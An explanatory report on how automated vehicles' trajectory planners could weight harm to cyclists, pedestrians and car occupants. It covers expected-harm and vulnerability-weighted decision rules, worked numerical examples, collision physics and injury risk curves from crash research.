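# Weighting Harms by Vulnerability in the Decision Rules of Autonomous Systems

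## How a decision rule shares out risk

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that software steers, accelerates and brakes. One part of that software, the trajectory planner, generates possible paths at short intervals, scores them and sends the best one to the controls. The scoring formula is the vehicle's decision rule. It usually trades progress and comfort against safety, and its safety term must quantify possible harm to people inside and around the vehicle.

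Road safety researchers have long treated people without a vehicle body around them as a separate group. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites the US National Safety Council's definition of a vulnerable road user as someone "unprotected by an outside shield" and therefore at greater risk of injury in any collision with a vehicle. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are the usual examples. According to figures the paper cites, these road users accounted for about 20% of US motor vehicle deaths in 2021, just over 8,500 people.

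A designer can make a decision rule account for a cyclist's vulnerability in two ways. One is to estimate how badly a collision would hurt the cyclist and include that estimate in the score. The other is to multiply the cyclist's estimated harm by a factor, on the view that it should count for more than the same harm to someone in a car. The two are easy to confuse because both make the vehicle steer further from the cyclist.

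### A car between a cyclist and another car

Suppose an automated car is passing between a cyclist on its right and another car on its left. If it moves a little to the left, a collision with the cyclist becomes less likely and a collision with the other car more likely. Slowing down or waiting might reduce both risks but would take longer. When the car does go through the gap, its lateral position determines how the remaining risk is divided between the cyclist and the people in the other car.

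Engineers have been programming a vehicle's position in its lane for more than a decade. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent granted to Google, describes software that predicts when the vehicle will be alongside each nearby object and sets a lateral distance to keep from it. The software then gives each distance a weight that determines how strongly it affects the vehicle's path. The patent calls for a wide gap beside large trucks and fast cars, and also beside motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians. A truck needs the wide gap because it can do a great deal of harm in a collision, and a cyclist needs it because the cyclist is likely to be the one hurt.

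Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a related case from a Google patent, in which an automated vehicle driving between a large truck and a small car leaves more room on the truck's side. Goodall presumes this is because hitting the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, Goodall argues, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have agreed to this transfer of risk. A human driver who keeps to one side of the lane affects a few nearby drivers, but software positions every vehicle that runs it in the same way, so even a small shift in probability eventually changes who gets hurt.

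### Risk, vulnerability, exposure and threat

The *risk* to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected if it happens. Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of one life. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply the same calculation to traffic, with a separate risk for each road user on each path the vehicle could take.

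Separate figures are necessary because a collision can harm one party much more than the other. In an example from *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), a cyclist who collides with a car faces much worse consequences than the car's passengers. Tolksdorf and colleagues also ran 683 simulated scenarios to compare a planner that minimised only the automated car's own risk with one that balanced it against the risks of everyone else. The balancing planner put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the automated car and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third version, which ignored the automated car's own risk, had the highest overall risk. The results are good evidence that the choice of whose risk to include changes how the car drives, but they are a poor guide to injury rates on real streets because they are scores from a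 simulation in which the other road users did not react to the car.

*Vulnerability* is a person's chance of suffering an injury of a stated severity in a given collision. A cyclist struck by a car at 40 km/h is more likely to be seriously injured than a driver struck at the same speed. But the driver of a small car that meets a truck at motorway speed may be more likely to be seriously injured than a cyclist hit by a car at walking pace. The label "vulnerable road user" sorts people by how they travel, so it can't be used to determine a person's chance of injury in a particular crash. Mukherjee and colleagues object to the label on similar grounds, because a fixed category can hide the circumstances that produce the danger. They also count drivers who supervise partly automated cars as vulnerable, and they include unclear legal responsibility among the sources of vulnerability. A rule for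 comparing collisions needs only the narrower sense of the word, which covers bodily injury.

*Exposure* is the time a person spends, or the distance they travel, within reach of a hazard. A courier who cycles six hours a day has far more exposure than a neighbour who rides to the shop on Saturdays, but the two may be equally likely to break a leg if the same car hits them at the same speed.

*Threat* is the harm a road user can do to others, and it depends mainly on mass and speed. Poszler and colleagues note that cyclists and pedestrians, being lighter and slower, impose much less risk on traffic than motor vehicles do.

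Vulnerability and threat are separate properties, although people who have more of one often have less of the other. A truck driver is a considerable threat and has little vulnerability in most collisions. A motorcyclist is both vulnerable and a threat, because the rider has no protective shell and a heavy machine at speed endangers anyone on foot. A child in the back of a heavy car is neither, because the car protects the child in most crashes and, although the car is a threat, the child is not driving it. Arguments for favouring the vulnerable and for burdening the threatening therefore support the same treatment of a cyclist but different treatment of a motorcyclist.

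In the calculation, exposure raises the probability of a collision. Vulnerability determines how much a person is harmed if one happens, and the threat one party poses increases the harm to the other.

### Three rules

Let x be a position the car could take, pᵢ(x) the probability that person i is in a collision if the car takes that position, and hᵢ(x) the harm that person i can expect from that collision. If harm means the chance of a serious injury, hᵢ(x) is that person's vulnerability in that collision.

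The headcount rule minimises the expected number of people in collisions, whatever their chance of injury:

N(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x)

The expected-harm rule minimises the sum of everyone's risk, with each person's harm counting equally:

H(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x)

A rule with a vulnerability weight multiplies each risk by a further number, wᵢ, before adding:

W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x)

In the simplest version, the weight wᵢ is 1 for someone in a car and more than 1 for a vulnerable road user. The weighted rule is the same as the expected-harm rule if every weight is 1. The expected-harm rule ranks positions as the headcount rule does if every hᵢ is the same.

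The headcount rule is close to plain collision avoidance, which *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes as the usual engineering approach. Collision avoidance minimises the probability of a crash, regardless of how many people are in it. Counting people is a modest improvement and needs no medical data, but it treats a bruised passenger and a crushed cyclist as equal. People's ordinary moral judgements seem to make finer distinctions. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments on dilemmas between a driver and five pedestrians. Most participants chose to save the five, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. Some working planners already include expected harm. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler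 and Lienkamp, 2022) fits separate harm estimates for protected and unprotected road users.

Multiplying probability by harm is a choice about how to value uncertain outcomes. Krügel and Uhl point out that preferring one certain death to two does not settle whether a one-in-two chance of one death is better than a one-in-three chance of two. Under the expected-harm rule it is better, because 0.50 expected deaths is fewer than 0.67, but other ways of valuing uncertain outcomes are also consistent with that preference. Goodall suggests that the value a rule places on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That would matter most when someone faces near-certain death, and probably much less in ordinary passing, where every probability is small.

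### The example in numbers

The following figures are invented. The automated car is empty, so only the cyclist and the three people in the other car are at risk. The automated car runs closer to the cyclist in position A and closer to the other car in position B. In a collision, the cyclist has a 0.30 chance of serious injury, and each person in the other car has a 0.02 chance.

| | Position A | Position B |
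|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting the cyclist | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Probability of hitting the car | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Expected people in collisions | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.000324 | 0.000192 |

These probabilities are far too high for a real vehicle. Poszler and colleagues mention that EU legislation uses one death in ten million hours of operation as an example value. The comparison still holds, because dividing every probability by the same number does not change how the positions rank.

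Under the headcount rule, the car should take position A. Position A has a score of 0.0010 for the cyclist plus 3 × 0.0004 for the occupants, or 0.0022. Position B has a score of 0.0004 + 3 × 0.0012, or 0.0040. The three occupants outnumber the cyclist, so the rule keeps the automated car away from them.

Under the expected-harm rule, the vehicle should take position B, which has the lower score. The score in A is 0.0010 × 0.30 for the cyclist plus 3 × 0.0004 × 0.02 for the occupants, or 0.000324. The score in B is 0.000192. Over a million passes, position A would seriously injure about 300 cyclists and 24 car occupants, while position B would seriously injure about 120 cyclists and 72 occupants. More people would be in collisions in B, but fewer would be seriously injured.

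The rule gives the cyclist more room without any vulnerability weight, because it counts everybody's injuries alike and a collision is fifteen times as likely to injure the cyclist seriously as to injure any one occupant. Position A would become equally good only if a designer discounted the cyclist's harm to about 27% of its value. A decent injury estimate may therefore be enough to make automated cars give cyclists more space.

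The expected-harm rule can also favour the position closer to the cyclist. This happens if the other car carries five people instead of three and each has a 0.05 chance of serious injury in a collision, perhaps because the car is older and lighter. The collision probabilities and the cyclist's 0.30 do not change. Position A, the closer one, now scores 0.00030 for the cyclist and 0.00010 for the occupants, a total of 0.00040. Position B scores 0.00012 and 0.00030, a total of 0.00042, so the rule narrowly favours A.

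Here a weight can change the outcome. With a weight w on the cyclist's risk, the scores become:

A: 0.00030w + 0.00010

B: 0.00012w + 0.00030

The two are equal when 0.00018w = 0.00020, or w is about 1.11. Any larger weight moves the automated car to position B. Over a million passes, that move would prevent about 180 serious injuries to cyclists and cause about 200 to people in the other car. Whenever the weight reverses the choice made by the expected-harm rule, total expected injuries go up.

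Published proposals use relative weights well above 1.11. The decision model of Poszler and colleagues first calculates each person's risk from collision probability and estimated harm. It later multiplies that risk by a "valence factor" for vulnerability, with illustrative values of 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for motor vehicles. A cyclist's risk therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a car occupant's, which is enough to reverse the second example. In the scenario that Poszler and colleagues work through, however, the factor does not change the choice, because the same path has the lowest total risk before and after weighting among the paths that pass their safety thresholds. A moderate weight changes the choice only when the options' total risks are already fairly close.

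### Estimating vulnerability and weighting it

Replacing headcount with expected harm changes what the rule measures. The designer then needs estimates of how often collisions of a given kind injure cyclists and car occupants, and can test those estimates against crash data. Adding a weight changes how much a measured harm counts, and better crash data cannot show that a weight of 1.6 is too high, because the weight is not a prediction.

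Adding a weight and raising the estimated chance of injury can produce identical behaviour. In the second example, a weight of 1.11 has the same effect as raising the cyclist's chance of a serious injury from 0.30 to 0.333. A designer who suspects that 0.30 is too low should correct the estimate. If the worry is that "serious injury" groups a broken thigh bone with a death, and that cyclists suffer more of the deaths, that is a reason to measure harm on a finer scale. A designer who leaves the estimate alone and adds a weight "because cyclists get hurt more easily" counts that fact twice, because the estimate already includes it.

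A reader may be unable to tell from the finished numbers which of the two a designer has done. Goodall reproduces a table from another Google patent that lists a risk magnitude of 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 5,000 for being hit by a large truck. The software multiplies each magnitude by a probability to get a penalty. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples. The twentyfold gap might reflect an estimate of how much worse the pedestrian's injuries would be, a judgement that harm to a pedestrian deserves more weight, or both. A regulator would need to know which in order to check the figure.

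Krügel and Uhl ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. They showed each of 1,807 people in Germany one traffic situation and asked them to position an automated car between two other road users with a 99-step slider. In some situations, the automated car was empty, with a cyclist on its right and a car carrying one to five people on its left. Participants learned that a smaller gap meant a higher chance of collision and that any collision would kill everyone involved. This made hᵢ equal for all, so a preference for the cyclist cannot be due to the cyclist's greater vulnerability.

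With one person in the other car, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.088). When the other car held more people, they moved the automated car towards the cyclist. Their choices mostly matched what both the headcount rule and the expected-harm rule would recommend when every collision is fatal. Krügel and Uhl interpret the remaining difference as a possible "small risk bonus" for the cyclist. The evidence for this is weak, and some participants may have treated the cyclist as more fragile despite the instructions.

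If the bonus is real, it needs a defence that would still hold if cyclists and car occupants were equally easy to injure. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists impose less risk on other people. This argument from threat would justify a smaller bonus for a fast motorcyclist than for a cyclist, even if a crash would hurt both equally. Other defences might appeal to inequality between road users, or to the claims of whoever stands to lose most. These are all moral arguments, and each would justify different weights.

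## From impact speed to injury

An expected-harm rule requires injury probabilities, which researchers estimate from records of real crashes. Their work explains why one collision can put a pedestrian in intensive care and leave the driver unhurt. But their estimates differ enough between studies to change what a vehicle should do.

### Change in velocity

When a car hits a pedestrian, the two push on each other with equal force for the same length of time, so their momentum (mass times velocity) changes by equal amounts. The pedestrian has far less mass, so the pedestrian's velocity changes far more. Injury researchers call this change in velocity delta-v. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review of crash research by the British charity Road Safety Foundation, describes delta-v as the best predictor of injury severity.

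Suppose two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ travel along the same line at velocities v₁ and v₂ and move together after the impact. Conservation of momentum fixes their common velocity u:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂)u

The difference between u and each body's initial velocity is its delta-v:

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · |v₁ − v₂|

Δv₂ = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂) · |v₁ − v₂|

The term |v₁ − v₂| is the closing speed. The lighter body always takes the larger share of it.

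If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, their common velocity after impact is 1,500 × 40 / 1,575, or 38.1 km/h. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A 2,500 kg pickup would increase the pedestrian's change in speed only to 38.8 km/h. Extra vehicle mass has little effect on this change because a pedestrian already takes on nearly the whole speed of an ordinary car.

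When two vehicles collide, the lighter one has the larger delta-v. The European Commission notes that one car may weigh three times as much as another, and a heavy goods vehicle twenty times as much as a car. If a 1,000 kg car and a 3,000 kg car collide head-on, each at 40 km/h, the lighter car's delta-v is 60 km/h and the heavier car's is 20 km/h.

A vehicle can do this calculation before a collision. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) estimates delta-v in advance from momentum and relates it to published injury curves. On the road, the software would have to guess the other vehicle's mass. The formula also assumes a full impact, in which the two bodies reach a common velocity, and this doesn't happen in a glancing blow.

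### What protects a body

Two people with the same delta-v can suffer very different injuries, because injury also depends on the distance over which the body changes speed. If the change is steady over a distance d, the acceleration is Δv² / 2d. To use invented numbers, a crumple zone and a seat belt might give a driver 0.6 m in which to change speed, while the sheet metal under a pedestrian's head might give way by 0.1 m. At a delta-v of 40 km/h, the driver's acceleration is then about 10 times that of gravity and the head's about 60 times.

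Seat belts and helmets lower the odds of severe brain injury even among people in the same kind of vehicle. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* (Baker, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites a European study that compared road users with belted car occupants. Motorcyclists with helmets had 2.8 times the odds of a severe brain injury, unbelted car occupants 3.9 times, pedestrians 9.2 times and motorcyclists without helmets 18.1 times.

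A pedestrian collision is usually several impacts in a row. Campolettano describes a sequence in which the bumper strikes the pedestrian, the body may move onto the hood, windshield or roof pillar, and finally it may hit the ground. Any of these impacts can cause the worst injury. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, traced the most severe injuries in German crashes to their causes. The initial contact caused 36% of them in collisions with passenger vehicles and 23% in collisions with trucks and buses. The underside of the vehicle caused 6% and 20% respectively, and heavy vehicles were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The momentum formula doesn't account for injuries from the underside, because it ends when the pedestrian reaches the vehicle's speed and doesn't show whether the vehicle then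 runs over them.

A car body protects occupants much less from some directions of impact than from others. In British data from 2010 reviewed by the Road Safety Foundation, drivers in frontal crashes with a delta-v of 30 mph (48 km/h) had a 3% chance of dying. Drivers in side impacts with the same delta-v had a 25% chance, compared with 7% for pedestrians hit by a car at 30 mph. The side-impact figure comes from only 118 drivers, and a delta-v of 30 mph in a side impact between cars of equal mass requires an impact speed of about 60 mph.

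### Grading injuries and fitting a curve

Most of this research grades injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine publishes. *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V* (Wang, 2022), a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the levels as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximum, meaning untreatable). Each injury gets its own score, and a person's highest score is the maximum AIS, or MAIS, so MAIS3+ means that the worst injury was at least serious. Some studies write MAIS3+F when they also count every death, whatever the person's MAIS.

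An injury risk function turns a speed into the probability of reaching such a level. Researchers usually fit one by logistic regression. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) gives a simple example from German crash records. Each crash supplies an impact speed and an outcome, which is 1 for a severe or fatal injury and 0 for a slight one. The regression then finds the S-shaped curve under which the recorded outcomes would have been most probable. In its usual form the curve is:

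p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

The constant a shifts the curve along the speed axis, and b sets how steeply it rises. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of injury, p / (1 − p), by e^b. The model can also include age, sex or vehicle height as further terms added to bv.

### Thresholds and risks at one speed

The best-known comparison of road users comes from Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*. They used the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose investigators go to crash sites and reconstruct each collision, and they fitted separate curves for people who collided with the front of a car. According to the Road Safety Foundation, the data covered 1,242 pedestrians, 2,477 cyclists, 424 motorcyclists and 7,383 car drivers. For people of median age, the risk of a MAIS3+ injury reached 10% at these closing speeds:

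| Road user | Closing speed at 10% risk |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 29 km/h |
| Cyclist | 44 km/h |
| Motorcyclist | 48 km/h |
| Car driver | 112 km/h |

The curves scored between 0.66 and 0.94 on a measure of how well they separated people with such injuries from people without them, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Pedestrians reach the threshold at much lower impact speeds than cyclists do. The Road Safety Foundation reports some guesses at why, including that cyclists may wear helmets, be fitter, and be injured more by the fall than by the car.

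Thresholds like these are useful for setting speed limits, because a road authority can choose a tolerable risk and read off the speed. A decision rule must do the reverse and estimate each person's risk from the approximate collision speed. The ratio of 112 to 29 can't be used for this, because risk rises along a curve and a pedestrian's risk at a given speed can be much more than four times a driver's.

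To compare risks at one speed, a designer needs the complete formulas. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, published one for pedestrians. The two researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over at 5 km/h or more. The journal version (2025) has the same coefficients. For MAIS3+ injuries and deaths, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where:

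z = −0.460 + 0.091S + 0.039H − 0.119M + 0.029A + 0.002SH

Each variable is a difference from the sample average. S is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, and H is the height of the hood's leading edge minus 85.25 cm. M is sex, coded as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, minus 0.59, and A is age minus 42.42 years. The last term allows the effect of speed to increase with hood height.

If a car of median height (75 cm) hits a pedestrian at 56 km/h, and the pedestrian's age and sex are set to their averages, S is 13.21, H is −10.25, and M and A are zero.

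z = −0.460 + 1.202 − 0.400 − 0.271 = 0.071

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.071), or 51.8%, the figure Monfort and Mueller report. For a pickup of median height, 109 cm, they report 90.5%, while the formula gives 90.9% because its coefficients are rounded. The figures in the journal version's discussion differ more from the formula. The discussion gives a serious injury risk of 62% at 50 km/h and 37% at 40 km/h, while the formula, with everything else at its average, gives 55% and 33%.

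Wang supplies a matching formula for car occupants in frontal crashes, in which D is delta-v in miles per hour:

p(MAIS3+) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−6.9774 + 0.1620D))

The following table gives the risks of a MAIS3+ injury, calculated with Monfort and Mueller's formula for pedestrians and Wang's for occupants.

| | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit by a median-height car at this speed | 15% | 26% | 52% |
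| Pedestrian hit by a median-height pickup at this speed | 21% | 52% | 91% |
| Car occupant with this delta-v | 1.9% | 5.0% | 21% |
| Car occupant, two identical cars head-on at this closing speed | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

At an equal delta-v of about 40 km/h, the pedestrian's risk is five times the occupant's. At an equal closing speed of 40 km/h, the pedestrian's risk is nearly forty times the occupant's, because the pedestrian's delta-v is almost the full closing speed, while that of each car in a collision between two identical cars is half. The larger ratio applies when an automated car compares hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h with hitting an oncoming car at a closing speed of 40 km/h.

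Injury risk also varies among car occupants. In the head-on crash between the 1,000 kg and 3,000 kg cars, Wang's formula gives an occupant of the light car a 28% chance of a MAIS3+ injury and an occupant of the heavy car a 0.7% chance. A rule with a single harm value for "people in cars" would not account for this fortyfold difference.

These comparisons are approximate. Monfort and Mueller adjusted their sample to resemble all police-reported pedestrian crashes, while Wang's data contain only crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Those crashes are more severe than average, so the table may overstate the risk to occupants, especially at low speeds. Wang's formula also has no term for seat belts.

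Baker and colleagues studied British data on 2,065 investigated collisions involving 5,374 people. For a given delta-v, pedestrians and cyclists were six times as likely as car occupants to suffer a moderate to severe brain injury. The four main kinds of damage, including skull fractures and bleeding around the brain, did not appear in pedestrians and cyclists below a delta-v of 8 km/h, or in car occupants below 19 km/h. The factor of six for brain injuries roughly agrees with the factor of five for all serious injuries, although the countries and methods differ.

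### Collisions from other directions

The curves so far describe frontal impacts. An automated car that passes a cyclist too closely is more likely to hit the handlebar with its side, so a planner needs injury estimates for every angle of impact. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published much of the recent work on these omnidirectional models.

For car occupants, McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, in *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, used two decades of US crash investigations to fit a continuous surface, so that risk changes smoothly with the direction of the force. The model estimates the risk of MAIS3+ and MAIS5+ injuries to adults in any crash without a rollover, and accounts for the occupant and the vehicle. They also discuss how to handle details that are unknown at the time of the crash, which for a planner would include the age of the people in the other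 car and whether they are wearing belts.

Collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists differ because both parties are moving and a side contact may be only a scrape. *Bridging the gap*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, combines the speeds of the car and the bicycle into one "Effective Collision Speed", which allows for friction when the two slide along each other. This measure strongly predicted injury in data on 6,576 cyclists. Most of the serious injuries were to the head, chest and legs.

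The same method works for motorcycles. In *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues analysed 2,499 collisions between motorcycles and passenger vehicles. Only 59% involved the front of the passenger vehicle, so an injury risk curve for frontal impacts would not cover the rest. Effective Collision Speed was the only significant predictor of the most severe injuries. Serious injuries were most common in the legs, which a helmet does not protect.

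### Which crashes get into the data

An injury risk function is based on recorded crashes, and crash databases over-represent severe ones. Police files almost always include a death but may omit a pedestrian who walks home with a bruise. A study that ignores this bias will overestimate the risk at a given impact speed. According to the Road Safety Foundation, a 2022 review from Monash University found that early risk curves overestimated the risk of death for this reason.

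Weighting can correct part of the bias. Monfort and Mueller weighted each crash so that the injuries in their sample matched national estimates for police-reported crashes. In the journal version, a crash that caused a minor injury has a weight of 2.4, and one that caused a severe or critical injury has a weight of 0.1. Weighting reduced the share of pedestrians with MAIS3+ injuries from 56% to about 25%, so the results depend heavily on the weights. Because the national estimates cover only police-reported crashes, weighting does not correct for the absence of unreported ones.

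GIDAS investigates a crash only if someone reports an injury, so damage-only crashes are missing from its data. In *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) estimated how many of these crashes had happened at each speed, added them and refitted the curves for car occupants. For occupants on the struck side of a car, the speed at which MAIS3+ risk reached 10% fell from 140 km/h to about half that.

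The direction of the change is surprising, since adding unhurt people should make crashes look safer. The shape of the curve probably explains it. Most of the added crashes happened at low speeds, which lowers the bottom of the curve and makes it rise more steeply, so it reaches 10% at a lower speed. The curve could also shift easily because only 12 of the 441 occupants in struck-side crashes had known injuries of level 3 or higher.

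*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* uses one curve for two impact zones because GIDAS had too few crashes in one of them for the regression to work. Wang fitted a separate curve for each severity level. For rear-end crashes above a delta-v of about 60 mph, the resulting formulas make a serious-or-worse injury more probable than a moderate-or-worse one, which is impossible. Wang corrected the resulting negative probabilities by hand, and software that uses the published formulas directly would need the same correction.

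Estimates vary widely with the sample and method. Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled 20 studies in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* and found a 10% risk of death at 37 km/h, though the studies showed signs of publication bias. Monfort and Mueller put the 10% point at 50 km/h and cite German research that puts it at 56 km/h. For MAIS3+ injuries to pedestrians, *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, by Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, puts the 10% point at 34 km/h. At that speed, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 19% risk for a median-height car.

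A factor of two is large for a decision rule, since an 11% change in the cyclist's estimate was enough to reverse the choice in the earlier example with five people in the other car. The ranking of road users is much more certain than the exact numbers. Campolettano and colleagues put the 10% point at 49 km/h for cyclists and motorcyclists and at a closing speed of 99 km/h for frontal car crashes, so pedestrians are again the most vulnerable and car occupants by far the least.

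### Vehicle height

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between vehicles. Monfort and Mueller found that US pedestrians reached the same injury risk at speeds 20% to 40% lower than in the German data. Their curve nearly matched the German one when they recalculated it for a median-height car alone, and 87% of the vehicles in the German sample were passenger cars. Tall American vehicles seem to explain most of the gap. A high hood strikes an adult's torso above the centre of gravity and is more likely to throw the person forward, into the vehicle's path, than to roll them onto the hood.

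The evidence for this effect is uneven. A higher hood significantly raised the risk of MAIS3+ injury (p = 0.033) and made that risk rise more steeply with speed, though the second result was only just significant (p = 0.047). The difference between 51.8% and 90.5% at 56 km/h depends on both results. At 24 km/h the risks are similar, at 9.4% for the car and 10.8% for the pickup. Monfort and Mueller also call the height effect significant for moderate-or-worse injuries, but its p-value of 0.083 misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect on deaths was not significant (p = 0.153). The sample contained only 18 pickups, although the 67 SUVs also helped to estimate the effect of height.

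Larger studies suggest that front-end height does affect the risk of death. Robinson et al. (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries*, cite research in which an extra 10 cm of front-end height raised the odds of death by 22% for US pedestrians and 27% for vulnerable road users in Belgium. Monfort and Mueller's estimate for deaths is higher, at roughly 60% per 10 cm, but it is so imprecise that it is compatible with both figures.

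In Great Britain the effect on adults is smaller. *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries to Pedestrians* (Goodman, Edwards and Laverty, 2025) compared 359,003 pedestrians and cyclists injured by cars or SUVs. For adults, the odds of dying were 14% higher if the vehicle was an SUV, but adult pedestrians did not have higher odds of a serious or fatal injury. The police records contain speed limits but no impact speeds, so driving speed could explain part of any difference. Heavier vehicles also did more harm. Since mass barely changes a pedestrian's delta-v, the reason may be that heavier vehicles tend to have taller and blunter fronts.

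### Age, sex and children

Older people are generally easier to injure. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 30-year-old a 20% chance of a MAIS3+ injury when hit by a median-height car at 40 km/h, and a 70-year-old a 44% chance. The Road Safety Foundation reports a similar pattern in the 2022 German curves, where a 65-year-old motorcyclist reaches 10% risk at about 30 km/h, compared with 48 km/h at the median age of 37. In Austrian records, *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex* found that cyclists aged 60 and over had significantly higher odds of serious injury than younger cyclists, but it found no significant age difference among pedestrians.

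Sex matters much less. Monfort and Mueller found no meaningful difference between men and women, and Schubert and colleagues found one among cyclists only when they also counted moderate injuries. Even a real effect does not settle whether a decision rule may use a person's apparent age or sex.

The evidence for children is poor. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, because a hood that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's head. The 2022 German curves leave out everyone under 15, and McMurry and colleagues modelled only adults. A planner that used such a formula for a child could badly misjudge the risk. For a 6-year-old, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of 11% at 40 km/h, compared with 26% for an adult of average age, because it extends the adult trend to younger ages.

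Schubert and colleagues included children in their model of pedestrian collisions and found the opposite, that children were at higher risk than young adults. Vehicle size also seems to matter more for children. Goodman and colleagues found that an SUV tripled the odds of death for children under 10 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). But the 2010 British analysis found a lower risk of death for child pedestrians than for those aged 15 and over. Until better data settle this, a designer would do well to assume that a child is at least as vulnerable as an adult.

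### Harm below the threshold

A rule that counts only MAIS3+ injuries gives milder injuries no weight. Campolettano cites German data in which about 88% of pedestrian collisions caused nothing worse than a MAIS2 injury. The Road Safety Foundation points out that certain life-changing leg injuries score only 2, and that a neck injury with a score of 1 can have long-term effects. Because MAIS records only the worst injury, it also doesn't distinguish one serious injury from four.

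The choice of injury threshold changes how vulnerable people appear relative to one another. At 40 km/h, under the table's assumptions, a pedestrian's risk of a MAIS3+ injury is five times that of an occupant with an equal delta-v. For MAIS2+ injuries, the risks are 53% for the pedestrian and 20% for the occupant, a ratio of less than three. The threshold also affects which speeds appear safe for car occupants. In head-on crashes, Lübbe and colleagues found a 10% risk of a MAIS2+ injury at an impact speed of 25 km/h, but the same risk of a MAIS3+ injury only at 70 to 75 km/h.

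A designer can avoid a single cut-off by using several curves. Subtracting the MAIS3+ probability from the MAIS2+ probability gives the chance that the worst injury is exactly moderate, and Wang derives a separate curve for each level in this way. The expected harm is then a sum over the levels:

hᵢ = Σₖ P(MAIS = k) · cₖ

Here cₖ is the harm that the designer assigns to level k. Crash data can supply the probabilities, but to set cₖ the designer has to decide how many broken wrists are as bad as one death, and the answer should depend partly on how long people live with their injuries. Lübbe and colleagues mention one existing measure of lasting harm, which counts any injury that leaves a permanent medical disability of 1% or more.

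## How safety ratings count harm to people outside the vehicle

Consumer safety programmes have published scores based on injury measurements since the late 1970s. Each programme has to choose whose injuries to count and how to combine them, as does the designer of a decision rule.

### The US star rating

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives new cars one to five stars. In its frontal test, a car with dummies in the front seats hits a rigid wall at 56 km/h. Sensors record the loads on each dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs, and injury risk functions convert each reading into a probability of injury. NHTSA combines the four probabilities like this:

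P = 1 − (1 − P_head)(1 − P_neck)(1 − P_chest)(1 − P_thigh)

Each bracket is the chance that one body region is not injured. Their product is the chance that none of the four is injured, so P is the chance of at least one injury. With invented probabilities of 2%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the product is 0.885 and P is 11.5%. NHTSA then divides P by a baseline risk, which was 15% when the method took effect for model year 2011, to get a relative risk. In this example the relative risk is 0.77, and a lower relative risk earns more stars.

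The formula assumes that injuries to different body regions are independent. In real crashes they tend to occur together, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance of at least one injury. A designer could still use it to combine separate estimates for the head, chest and legs into one person's harm estimate, hᵢ.

The star rating does not count harm to people outside the car, so a car gets the same stars however badly its front would injure a pedestrian. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added pedestrian protection tests to the programme. It adopted most of the methods of Euro NCAP, the programme's European counterpart, including the injury limits and the scoring of impact points. NHTSA also said it would use its website to identify vehicles that meet a minimum threshold.

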